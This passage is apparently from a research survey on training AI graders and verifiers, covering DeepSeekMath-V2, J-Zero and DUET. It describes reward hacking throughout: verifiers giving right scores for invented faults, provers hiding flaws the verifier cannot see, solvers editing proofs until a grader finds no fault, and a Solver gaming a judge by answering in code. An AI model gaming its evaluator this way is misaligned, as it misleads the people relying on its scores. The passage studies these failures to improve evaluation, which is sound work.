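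Other projects use more labels. *AutoMetrics* needs about 80 ratings, and even then the results can be unstable. On its smallest dataset, which has 72 travel-planning examples, the metric's correlation with human ratings was 0.37 with one language model and slightly below zero with another. *GrowLoop* (2026), which evolves a rubric for judging conversations, starts from 50 cases labeled by three experts and tests the rubric on 178 others. It uses only starting cases on which all three experts agreed, which makes the labels more trustworthy. But the experts agreed on only about half of the responses in the test set, so the starting cases provide little guidance for judging the other half.

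Adding a strong model's verdicts does not make up for the shortage of labels either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* studies methods that use a few good labels to correct many verdicts from a model judge. It proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, such methods can at best halve the number of labels needed, so ten labels would be as useful as twenty at most. The theorem is about measuring a model's performance, not choosing detectors, but it gives reason to doubt that unlabelled outputs can compensate for having so few trusted examples.

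### What depends on the outside judge

The anchor missed the gaming, so catching it depended on the judge. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) studies judges without reference answers and argues that a judge's ability to evaluate answers is limited by its ability to produce them. A judge could therefore notice padding or a missing section in a financial report but miss an error in a calculation it could not have done itself. If the skills learn to exploit such mistakes, the audit will probably pass them.

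A capable judge also has to see the whole work. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), the first round of grading showed the evaluators only the beginning and end of long answers to save money. An audit found that they had seen about 6% of the text of a long report. When they graded the same 20 reports in full, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share that passed a check for internal contradictions fell from 90% to 5%.

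*SkillLift* also limits the damage from a bad rubric by using the rubric only to guide the search and the true score to pick the final skill. A bad rubric then wastes effort but doesn't decide the outcome. This works only where a true score exists and the developers can compute it a few times. Reports have no true score, and the nearest substitute is to have people who know the subject read some of them.

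## DeepSeekMath-V2: retraining a proof verifier as the prover improves

The Red Queen Gödel Machine and Double Ratchet improve their evaluators by rewriting text and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead retrained its evaluator's weights. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models, a prover that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and a verifier that grades them.

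Programs such as Lean can check only proofs written in a formal language. Developers had mostly trained models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer. The graders in the Red Queen Gödel Machine's proof experiments could consult a reference solution, but unsolved problems don't have one, so DeepSeek wanted a verifier that could work without it.

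### Learning to grade from human scores

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, its reward in training is

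$$R_{format} \cdot R_{score}, \qquad R_{score} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $R_{format}$ is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Giving 0.5 to a proof that the experts scored 0 therefore earns half the reward.

This reward does not depend on whether the listed faults are real. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts score it 0. If the verifier overlooks the division, objects to a correct step elsewhere and also gives 0, it earns the full reward. Training then reinforces the false objection, and a prover that acts on it will change the wrong step.

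DeepSeek's remedy was a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's criticisms. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from those grades to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Its verdict $R_{meta}$ became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{format} \cdot R_{score} \cdot R_{meta}.$$

If all the reported faults are invented, $R_{meta}$ is 0 and so is the reward. The meta-verifier does not look for faults that the verifier missed. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. However, passing a bad proof lowers the verifier's $R_{score}$.

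With the meta-verifier in place, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a validation set, while its proof scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Other models also often give the right score for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'.

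### Rewarding the prover for assessing its own proof

When the prover wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. DeepSeek therefore made self-assessment part of the prover's reward. The prover writes a proof $Y$, then an analysis $Z$ in the verifier's format with its own score $s'$. If the verifier scores the proof at $s$, the reward is

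$$R = R_{format} \cdot (0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{meta}(Z).$$

These are the rewards for some typical cases, assuming that the meta-verifier finds nothing wrong with the self-assessment:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Most of the reward depends on the proof, but if the prover can't repair a proof, it gets more reward for reporting the faults than for hiding them. It gets even more if it finds and fixes them before answering.

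"Accurate" here means agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a prover that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that calls the proof complete receives 1.00. The reward therefore encourages honest self-assessment only for flaws that the verifier detects.

The self-assessment term may not be essential. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained an NVIDIA model with largely the same reward as DeepSeek's, but put all the weight on the proof. Their system, which combined that model with two others, still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

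### Labels from repeated verification

As the prover improves, its obvious mistakes disappear and the subtle ones remain. The verifier may miss these in a single reading, and human experts need more time to find them. But the hard proofs are also the ones the verifier most needs to learn from. DeepSeek labels them by having the verifier read each proof many times:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
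2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports faults $m$ times. The analysis is valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The procedure finds the lowest score in any analysis. If at least $k$ valid analyses gave that score, it becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to human experts.

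Shao and colleagues do not give their values for $n$, $m$ and $k$. Here is how the rule works with eight analyses, five checks on each, and at least two valid analyses needed for a low label:

| Proof | Scores in the eight analyses | Result of the checks | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 five times, 0 three times | Two of the three 0s confirmed | 0 |
| B | 1 seven times, 0.5 once | The 0.5 not confirmed | 1 |
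| C | 1 seven times, 0 once | The 0 confirmed | None |
| D | 1 four times, 0.5 three times, 0 once | The 0.5s confirmed, the 0 not | None |

The rule gives more weight to a confirmed fault than to the readings in which the verifier found nothing, which makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof. A majority vote would have passed proof A by five to three. Training on the rule's label teaches the verifier to find in one reading a fault that it had found in only some of eight.

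Suppose the verifier has a 20% chance of spotting a certain fatal flaw in any one reading, and the meta-verifier always confirms the flaw when it is spotted. In eight independent readings, the verifier has a 50% chance of finding the flaw at least twice, which gives the proof the right label. It has a 34% chance of finding the flaw exactly once, which leaves the proof unlabeled, and a 17% chance of missing it every time, in which case the proof is wrongly labeled as correct. With 32 readings, the chance of the right label is above 99%.

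The calculation does not hold for a flaw that the verifier never detects, however many times it reads the proof. The rule would then label the flawed proof correct, and retraining on that label would reinforce the verifier's error.

When Moshkov and colleagues audited 300 proofs, they found a wrong one that had received full marks in all 24 readings, eight by each of three versions of their model. There is an explicit counterexample to the proof's result. DeepSeek's labelling rule would have given the proof a 1 on the same readings. At the 2026 olympiad, both their verifier and a separate jury of models from other companies scored the system about two points above its official total. The whole difference came from two proofs that the official graders had each given one point out of seven.

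In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe how a solver that revises its proof in response to a grader can keep removing whatever the grader objects to until the grader finds no fault in a proof that is still wrong. They suspect that this is why DeepSeek grades each proof 64 times when it searches for a solution. Their own method takes a doubtful step out of the proof and tries to prove both the step and its negation from scratch, so the surrounding argument can't influence the check.

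Labels can also come from outside the model. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label every step of 10,634 natural-language proofs, then trains verifiers on them. After training, these verifiers don't need formal proofs. But the study did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so it's unclear how much the exact labels helped.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure.

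### What stays fixed at each stage

Each round trains the verifier first and the prover second:

| Stage | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The set of labelled proofs | The prover's proofs, the verifier and the meta-verifier |
| Training the verifier | The verifier's weights | The labels and the meta-verifier |
| Training the prover | The prover's weights | The verifier that supplies the reward |

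The prover starts each round as a copy of the newly trained verifier. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines the previous round's proving and grading skills. The prover and verifier therefore share much of what they have learned, probably including some blind spots. The trained verifier can also do the meta-verifier's job, though the paper does not specify which copy does it in later rounds.

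The grading instructions and the original expert scores tie the process to human judgment. However, Shao and colleagues don't describe a test that a retrained verifier must pass before it replaces the old one, whereas the Red Queen Gödel Machine requires a challenger to pass one. The method also has no equivalent of selective erasure, because the old verifier's rewards have already shaped the prover's weights.

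### The scores and who gave them

| Test | Problems | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own problems | 91, with eight proofs each | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's final verifier |
| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 solved (83.3% of points) | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 solved, 1 partly (73.8%) | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024, a competition for undergraduates | 12 | 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |
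| IMO-ProofBench, basic set | 30 | 99.0% | DeepSeek's experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced set | 30 | 61.9% | DeepSeek's experts |

The percentages for IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, appear in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is the weakest of these results, because the verifier that graded the proofs came from the same training process as the prover. The expert scores are more trustworthy, although they are not official competition marks. They also offer some evidence about the verifier. The proofs that experts judged fully correct had passed all 64 of its checks, and on the unsolved problems, the prover had usually identified the real faults in its own work.

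The competition results came from a very large search that started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Dang and colleagues estimate that this cost up to $3,000 per problem.

### Did retraining the verifier make the difference?

The paper does not show what effect retraining the verifier on new proofs had. Its only before-and-after figure for the verifier, the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, measures the effect of adding the meta-verifier. It also has no comparison run in which the prover trained for just as long against the first verifier.

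Search at test time clearly matters. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model with 685 billion weights. DeepSeek's two expert-graded scores, which include search on the hardest problems, average about 80%. Different graders marked the two sets of proofs, so the 22-point gap is only a rough estimate of what the search added.

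Qu and colleagues got a similar score from a model with only 4 billion weights, trained against a fixed grader that had a detailed marking scheme for each problem. With a search of its own, the model reached 57% on the same benchmark. However, it had first learned from 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it may have inherited some of the benefit of the retrained verifier.

Dang and colleagues also applied their search method to DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, without any retraining. Its score on the advanced set rose from 15.2% for a single attempt to 66.7%, slightly above DeepSeekMath-V2's 61.9%, though an automatic grader marked these proofs. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a version of the model that reasons at greater length scored 35 out of 42 (83.3%) at IMO 2025, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2.

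Separating the effects would require training at least two provers from the same starting model with the same amount of computation, one against a frozen verifier and the other against an updated one. Both would need to use the same verifier during the final search, because a better verifier also helps there. Human experts would then have to grade the proofs without knowing which prover wrote them.

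### AI proof writing since 2025

DeepSeek's scores are now far below the best results. By 2026, Dang and colleagues had reached 87.6% on the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of about $9 per problem. Those proofs were also graded automatically. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at IMO 2026 on solutions submitted to the organisers. The NVIDIA system scored 30 out of 42.

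AI has since moved well beyond competitions. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that it was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems mathematicians had solved with AI since September. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so programs could check it without relying on a learned verifier.

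Grading proofs written in ordinary language was still difficult for leading models in mid-2026. Kong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs in their tests. They also trained their own verifier, using a reward from a meta-verifier that could compare each analysis with an expert's. On held-out proofs, their verifier balanced accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones much better than GPT-5.5 did, but it had to read each proof eight times and accept only those that passed every time.

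## J-Zero: training a judge without human labels

DeepSeek's verifier first learned from proofs that experts had scored. A proof is right or wrong, but a resignation letter or a holiday plan has no correct version, and readers can only prefer one draft to another. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) presents a system that trains on both kinds of task and keeps updating its judge without new human labels.

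A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger and Solver start as copies of the same language model, and the Judge is a separate reward model. In each iteration, the Challenger trains for 5 steps and the Solver for 15, both against a fixed Judge. The Judge then trains for 8 steps while the other two stay fixed. Each iteration is therefore a short epoch that ends with an update to the evaluator.

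The game between Challenger and Solver predates J-Zero. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both roles with a fixed reward model. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons against its starting version, about as many as a model trained on real instructions (40.9%). But some runs degenerated. With one particular reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when no one had asked for code. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model judge limits what the Solver can learn and encourages it to game the judge, so they don't use one. J-Zero keeps the Judge and tries to raise that limit by training it.

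### What each model is rewarded for

The Solver's reward is the Judge's score for its answer,

$$r_{i,j} = \sigma\big(J(x_i, y_{i,j})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x_i$ is a task, $y_{i,j}$ is the Solver's $j$-th answer to it, and $J$ is the Judge's raw score. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1, so a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88.

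The Challenger earns more when the Solver does badly:

$$r^C_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \bar r_i - \lambda\,\frac{|C_i|}{N}\right).$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the Solver's average score on task $i$, $N$ is the number of tasks in the batch, $|C_i|$ is the number of tasks worded nearly the same as task $i$, including itself, and $\lambda$ scales the repetition penalty. In a batch of 20 tasks with $\lambda = 1$, a task unlike any other, on which the Solver averages 0.4, gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.55. A harder task with an average of 0.3 gets only 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.30 if it is one of eight near-copies. A task in the wrong format gets a negative reward.

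Low scores can also mean that a task is impossible. After 1,000 iterations, the Challenger in the experiment by Kuba and colleagues was asking for instructions to build a submarine that runs on a single scuba tank. J-Zero therefore filters the tasks before the Solver trains on them. The Solver answers each candidate several times, and the system keeps the tasks on which its scores vary most. The training method measures each answer against the others for the same task,

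$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}_j(r_{i,j})}{\text{std}_j(r_{i,j})},$$

so a task on which every answer scores 0.1 teaches the Solver nothing, and neither does one on which every answer scores 0.9.

The "zero" in the name applies only to the tasks and labels inside this loop. The Judge began as an 8-billion-weight reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), trained on 26 million pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. Human annotators verified a core of these labels, and language models extended their judgments to the rest. In a test of one round of this process, human checking raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1. J-Zero's own updates use far less data, with 512 pairs per iteration (eight steps of 64 pairs) and about 5,000 over ten iterations.

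### Labels from the way an answer was made

Training the Judge inside the loop would mostly reinforce its existing errors if the Judge labelled its own training pairs by marking the answer it scored higher as better. For example, a judge that overrates flowery prose would label the flowery answer as better and then learn to overrate such prose even more.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, accept part of this objection. Everything in a closed loop comes from the same weights, so the loop creates no new information in Claude Shannon's sense, which ignores how much computing is needed to use the information. But a real model has limited computing power, and the loop can turn what is only implicit in its weights into something it can learn from. This works when one role has an easier job than another. For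 example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is much harder. The role that multiplies them gets a hard problem with a known answer, which is useful for training a solver even though the multiplication added no information.

J-Zero looks for a similar imbalance in the quality of answers. It uses two ways of producing a pair in which one answer ought to be better, whatever the Judge's scores are:

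- **Role pairs.** The Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the label favours the Solver. Training has rewarded the Solver for good answers and the Challenger only for hard tasks.
- **Subtask pairs.** The Challenger splits a task into three to five simpler ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger assembles the results. The label favours the assembled answer over one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

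One task is to plan a week in Paris for a family with two children. The Challenger split it into travel from New York, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and layout. A single attempt might neglect one of these parts, but the assembled answer combines separate work on each.

The two kinds of pair cover different ranges of quality. Role pairs contain nothing better than the Solver's current answers, so a Judge trained only on them might not recognise better answers. Subtask pairs are meant to include answers that the Solver can't yet write in one go but may be able to a few iterations later.

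Other projects also label answers by how they were produced. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) trained a judge on pairs in which one answer was designed to be worse, and the judge matched or beat reward models trained from the same starting model on human annotations. G-Zero ranks the answer a model writes with a hint above the one it writes without a hint. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) labeled a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's.

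However, role pairs are less independent of the Judge than they look. The Solver is trained to raise the Judge's scores, so its answers differ from the Challenger's partly in ways the Judge already favours. If the Judge overrates long answers, the Solver will write longer ones, and the role pairs will then train the Judge to prefer longer answers. Subtask pairs avoid this feedback loop, but assembled answers may have a recognisable style of their own.

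A small, consistent difference in style can have a large effect. Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold headings and the other had two. The model went from using about 6 headings per answer to using 81. They trained the answering model directly instead of a judge, but used a closely related loss function.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference between two scores into a probability that one answer is better. J-Zero trains the Judge to give the labelled winner a high probability, by minimising

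$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the answer that the label favours and $y^-$ is the other one. Here are some examples:

| Raw score of $y^+$ | Raw score of $y^-$ | Probability that $y^+$ is better | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training pushes the Judge to widen the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability. That strength is 0.73 in the top row and 0.05 in the bottom row, so a pair in the wrong order changes the Judge about 15 times as much as one it already ranks correctly and confidently.

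The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. This does little harm to the Solver's training, which compares answers to the same task. But the Challenger's reward compares average scores across different tasks, and the loss does nothing to keep those comparable. If an update happened to lower the scores of all poems, writing poems would look like a hard task.

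The loss also shows how many wrong labels the Judge can tolerate. If a share $p$ of the labels is right and the Judge can't tell which ones, the loss is lowest when the gap between the better and the worse answer is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 88% of the labels right, the best gap is about 2. With 66% right, it shrinks to 0.66, a weaker preference but still the correct one. Below 50%, the gap is negative, and the Judge learns to prefer the worse answer.

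### Checking the labels with an outside model

Chu and colleagues checked their labels for the training pairs from a run with 4-billion-parameter models. They showed each pair in both orders to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the loop, and asked which answer was better. They excluded ties.

Claude agreed with 87.9% of the role labels in the first iteration but only about 66% later. Chu and colleagues attribute the fall to the harder tasks, on which both models do poorly and the gap between them narrows. The subtask labels were mostly wrong at first. Claude preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first iteration and in fewer than half until the fourth, but in roughly 70 to 80% later.

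The paper's explanation is that splitting a task helps only when the Solver can handle the parts. Formatting may also have played a role, because Claude was instructed to penalise answers with leftover labels such as "Subtask 1", and a model with little training is more likely to leave those in.

Judge training used equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so averaging the two rates gives about 54% correct labels in the first iteration, barely above chance, and around 70% later. The early updates were small, which probably limited the damage from incorrect labels.

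Like the 77% for Double Ratchet's reports, these rates cover only decided pairs, and such rates can leave out most of the data. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) labelled the larger of two models' answers as the better one, but known answers could rank only about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because both answers in the other pairs were wrong. Where the known answers could rank a pair, the labels agreed with them 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks and about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks.

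RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models with its own labels, provides a second check that does not depend on Claude. The Judge's accuracy on it rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run. Nearly all of the improvement was on hard pairs, in which the better answer is the plainer one. Accuracy on these rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. On easy pairs, in which the better answer is also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The Judge became less likely to choose a worse but more elaborate answer, which is good evidence against the worry that the loop would amplify a preference for polish.

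### A frozen Judge against an updated one

The central experiment runs the same loop twice from Qwen3-4B-Base, once with a frozen Judge and once with updates. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and three open-ended ones:

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| After training with a frozen Judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
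| After training with an updated Judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Training against a frozen Judge accounts for 7.81 of the 9.47 points gained on checkable tasks (about 82%) and 6.79 of the 11.23 gained on open-ended tasks (about 60%). So most of the improvement comes from training against a good reward model. Updating that model adds the other 1.7 points on checkable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended tasks.

This also affects the comparison with other methods. J-Zero beats R-Zero, a system that rewards the answer most of its samples agree on, by 4.7 points on checkable tasks and 8.2 on open-ended ones. But the frozen version already beats R-Zero by 3.1 and 3.7 points, and R-Zero did not have a reward model trained on 26 million comparisons.

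The two runs stay close for three iterations. After that, the frozen version levels off while the updated one improves in every iteration through the tenth and last. The runs separate just as the subtask labels become more reliable than chance, which is consistent with those pairs driving the later gains. R-Zero and G-Zero both peak at the second iteration. *EvoRS* (2026), in which an agent rewrites the whole scoring program during training, likewise found that even a comprehensive fixed reward system became unreliable on writing and role-play.

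Chu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to saturation, but gaming could produce the same benchmark curve. One could tell the two apart from the frozen Judge's own scores, which would bunch together under saturation and keep rising under gaming.

A run with a smaller Judge doesn't fit the idea of a ceiling very well. Its 3-billion-weight Judge starts out much weaker (81.1% on RM-Bench), so a Solver trained against it should level off sooner. But when both Judges were frozen, the Solver trained against the smaller one scored slightly lower on checkable tasks (52.06) and clearly higher on open-ended ones (19.58 against 16.37). Either RM-Bench accuracy poorly predicts how useful a Judge is in training, or scores vary by several points between runs, in which case the 4.4-point benefit of updating is less certain than it looks. Updating also helped with the smaller Judge, by 0.6 points on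 checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones.

Removing one kind of pair at a time gives another puzzling result. These are the averages of the checkable and open-ended scores:

| Pairs used to update the Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 34.54 |
| Role pairs only | 35.95 |
| Subtask pairs only | 36.62 |
| Both | 37.59 |

Subtask pairs alone work better than role pairs alone, although most of the subtask labels were wrong for the first three iterations of the full run. Perhaps the later, better labels made up for the early ones. Some of the benefit may also come from changing the Judge at all, because a Judge that keeps changing is harder to game. A run with reversed or random labels would help to settle this, but *J-Zero* does not include one. Geng and colleagues ran such a control, and reversing the labels turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7.

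### Model-graded results and small models

The open-ended scores also come from model judges, which is a further weakness. Qwen3.6-27B graded AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, and part of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. Gemma 4 graded the creative writing. A Qwen judge may favour Qwen models, though this should matter less when both runs start from the same model. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 6.2% to 28.6%, which accounts for two-thirds of the open-ended gain. On the two parts of Arena-Hard, the win rates rose only from 2.5% to 4.8% and from 0.9% to 2.2%.

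Part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from the choice of starting model. Qwen3-4B-Base was not trained as an assistant, so training it with any sensible reward will teach it to answer requests properly. J-Zero improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already trained as an assistant, by only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

The largest Solver, which had 8 billion weights like the main Judge, gained 7.9 points on checkable tasks and 10.2 on open-ended ones. In their paper on self-play, Liu and colleagues reserve the term self-evolution for loops in which a model's own judgments train a stronger solver, and call it distillation when a stronger model teaches a weaker one. By that standard, much of the gain from the frozen Judge is probably distillation of the human preferences it had already learned. Updating the Judge could go beyond distillation, but testing that would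 require a Solver that already writes better answers than those in the Judge's original training data.

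## DUET and Verify by Doing: revising graders without labelled training data

J-Zero retrains its Judge's weights on pairs whose labels come from how the answers were produced. Two systems from late 2026 instead edit the written instructions and skills of a working agent and of the agent that grades it, without changing any weights or using reference answers. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improves the two agents on training tasks and then tests them on new ones. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts afresh on every task and uses the edits to get that one task right.

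### Why the ideal grader depends on the solver

DUET calls its working agent the solver. The grader can inspect the solver's work with tools, for example by running code on a workbook, and it returns a score and a written critique. Gao and colleagues define the ideal grader for a given solver as

$$\phi^\star(\theta) \in \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathcal{L}(G_\phi(x,y),\, q^\star(x,y))\big],$$

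where $x$ is a task, $y$ is the work of a solver with instructions $\theta$, and $G_\phi(x,y)$ is the verdict of a grader with instructions $\phi$. The true quality of the work is $q^\star$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the verdict is from it. The solver's instructions matter because the average covers only the work that this solver tends to produce.

Suppose one grader catches every missing row in a spreadsheet but no wrong formulas, and another does the reverse. An early solver leaves out rows in 30 of 100 workbooks and gets formulas wrong in 5 others, so the first grader makes fewer mistakes. A later solver leaves out rows in 2 workbooks and gets formulas wrong in 15, so the second grader does better. A grader that caught both kinds of error would be best for both solvers, so the case for changing the grader assumes that no available set of instructions catches every error.

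### How DUET revises the two agents

In each round, the solver attempts a batch of four or eight tasks and the grader scores the attempts. An update agent then revises the grader's instructions in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones. Changing one agent at a time makes it easier to tell what each change did.

The update agent compares the grader's report with the actual files and looks for a habit worth adding or correcting. It also searches the web for current practice and reviews the effects of earlier edits. DUET keeps scores from old graders, but scores from different rounds come from different graders, so it instructs the update agent to judge an edit by how the same tasks went when the solver repeated them.

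Each revision has an edit budget, an idea from *SkillOpt* (2026), which evolves an agent's skills. One edit is an unbroken stretch of changed text. With DUET's settings, the budget after $j$ of at most $J$ updates to an agent is

$$\beta_j = \text{round}\left[3 + \cos\frac{\pi j}{J}\right],$$

which gives four edits for roughly the first third of the updates, three for the middle third and two for the rest. The limit is fairly soft. If a revision is more than 15% over budget, the update agent gets one chance to shorten it, and DUET then rejects it only if it still has more than twice the permitted edits. The first revision of each agent has no limit, since most of the instructions start out empty. *SkillOpt* gives the reason for a budget: unlimited rewriting can erase useful rules, add conflicting ones or overreact to one failure.

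DUET also chooses which tasks to repeat. Once the solver has attempted every task twice, priority goes to the tasks with the highest value of

$$u_i = \mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{0.01\,\log \tau}{N_i}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average recent change in the score of task $i$ between attempts, $N_i$ is the number of recent changes on record, and $\tau$ is the number of rounds that count as recent. (In the first few rounds, the number of rounds so far replaces $\tau$.) With $\tau = 10$, a task whose score has just jumped from 0.4 to 0.8 gets 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. A task that has moved by an average of 0.05 over two repeats gets 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16. A task with no recent record goes to the front of the queue.

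A steady score suggests the solver has either mastered the task or can't yet make progress on it, while a changing score suggests there is still something to learn about the solver or the grader. But the rule also favours tasks on which the solver's results vary only by chance.

### DUET's results

Gao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for all three agents on four benchmarks. Finance Agent Benchmark consists of financial questions that require research, and τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations. The GDPval tasks involve producing professional work that includes an Excel workbook, and the score is how often a judge prefers it to a human expert's version. SpreadsheetBench tasks involve editing existing workbooks, and every checked cell must be correct.

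The comparison methods, SkillOpt and GEPA, revise only the solver. Their grader kept the empty instructions that DUET's grader started with. These are the solver's test scores in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Start | Better of SkillOpt and GEPA | DUET | DUET with the benchmark's own grader, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| τ²-Bench | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 86.1 |
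| GDPval | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

DUET leads the fixed-grader methods by 1.5 to 4.7 points. The lead is most convincing on Finance Agent Benchmark and SpreadsheetBench, where DUET's runs varied little. On τ²-Bench, the runs of the best competing method had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which is larger than DUET's lead.

The more impressive result is in the last column, where a grader that started with no instructions guided the solver about as well as the evaluator that produces each benchmark's final scores. It did better on two benchmarks, worse on one and equally well on the fourth. This is useful for teams that have tasks but no grader.

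It is less clear that improving the grader produced DUET's lead. When Gao and colleagues gave SkillOpt and GEPA the benchmarks' own graders, the two methods' scores changed by between -1.7 and +1.8 points. If the reference grader makes so little difference, a somewhat improved grader probably does not explain a lead of 4.7 points. DUET also still led by 0.1 to 4.2 points when all three methods used the reference grader. The update agent may matter more, because it reads the files, keeps a record of earlier edits and searches the web.

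### Does a better grader make a better solver?

A more direct test is to run DUET with one agent held fixed. On Finance Agent Benchmark, the full method beat a version that revised only the solver, and also one that revised the grader first and then froze it. When DUET revised only the grader, the grader barely improved, which supports the idea that it needs new behaviour to learn from. Other variants changed one design choice at a time:

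| Version | Solver's score | Grader's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Full method | 96.5% | 75.0% |
| Both agents revised in every round | 95.4% | 70.1% |
| Tasks taken in rotation | 95.9% | 62.7% |
| No edit budget | 95.7% | 67.2% |

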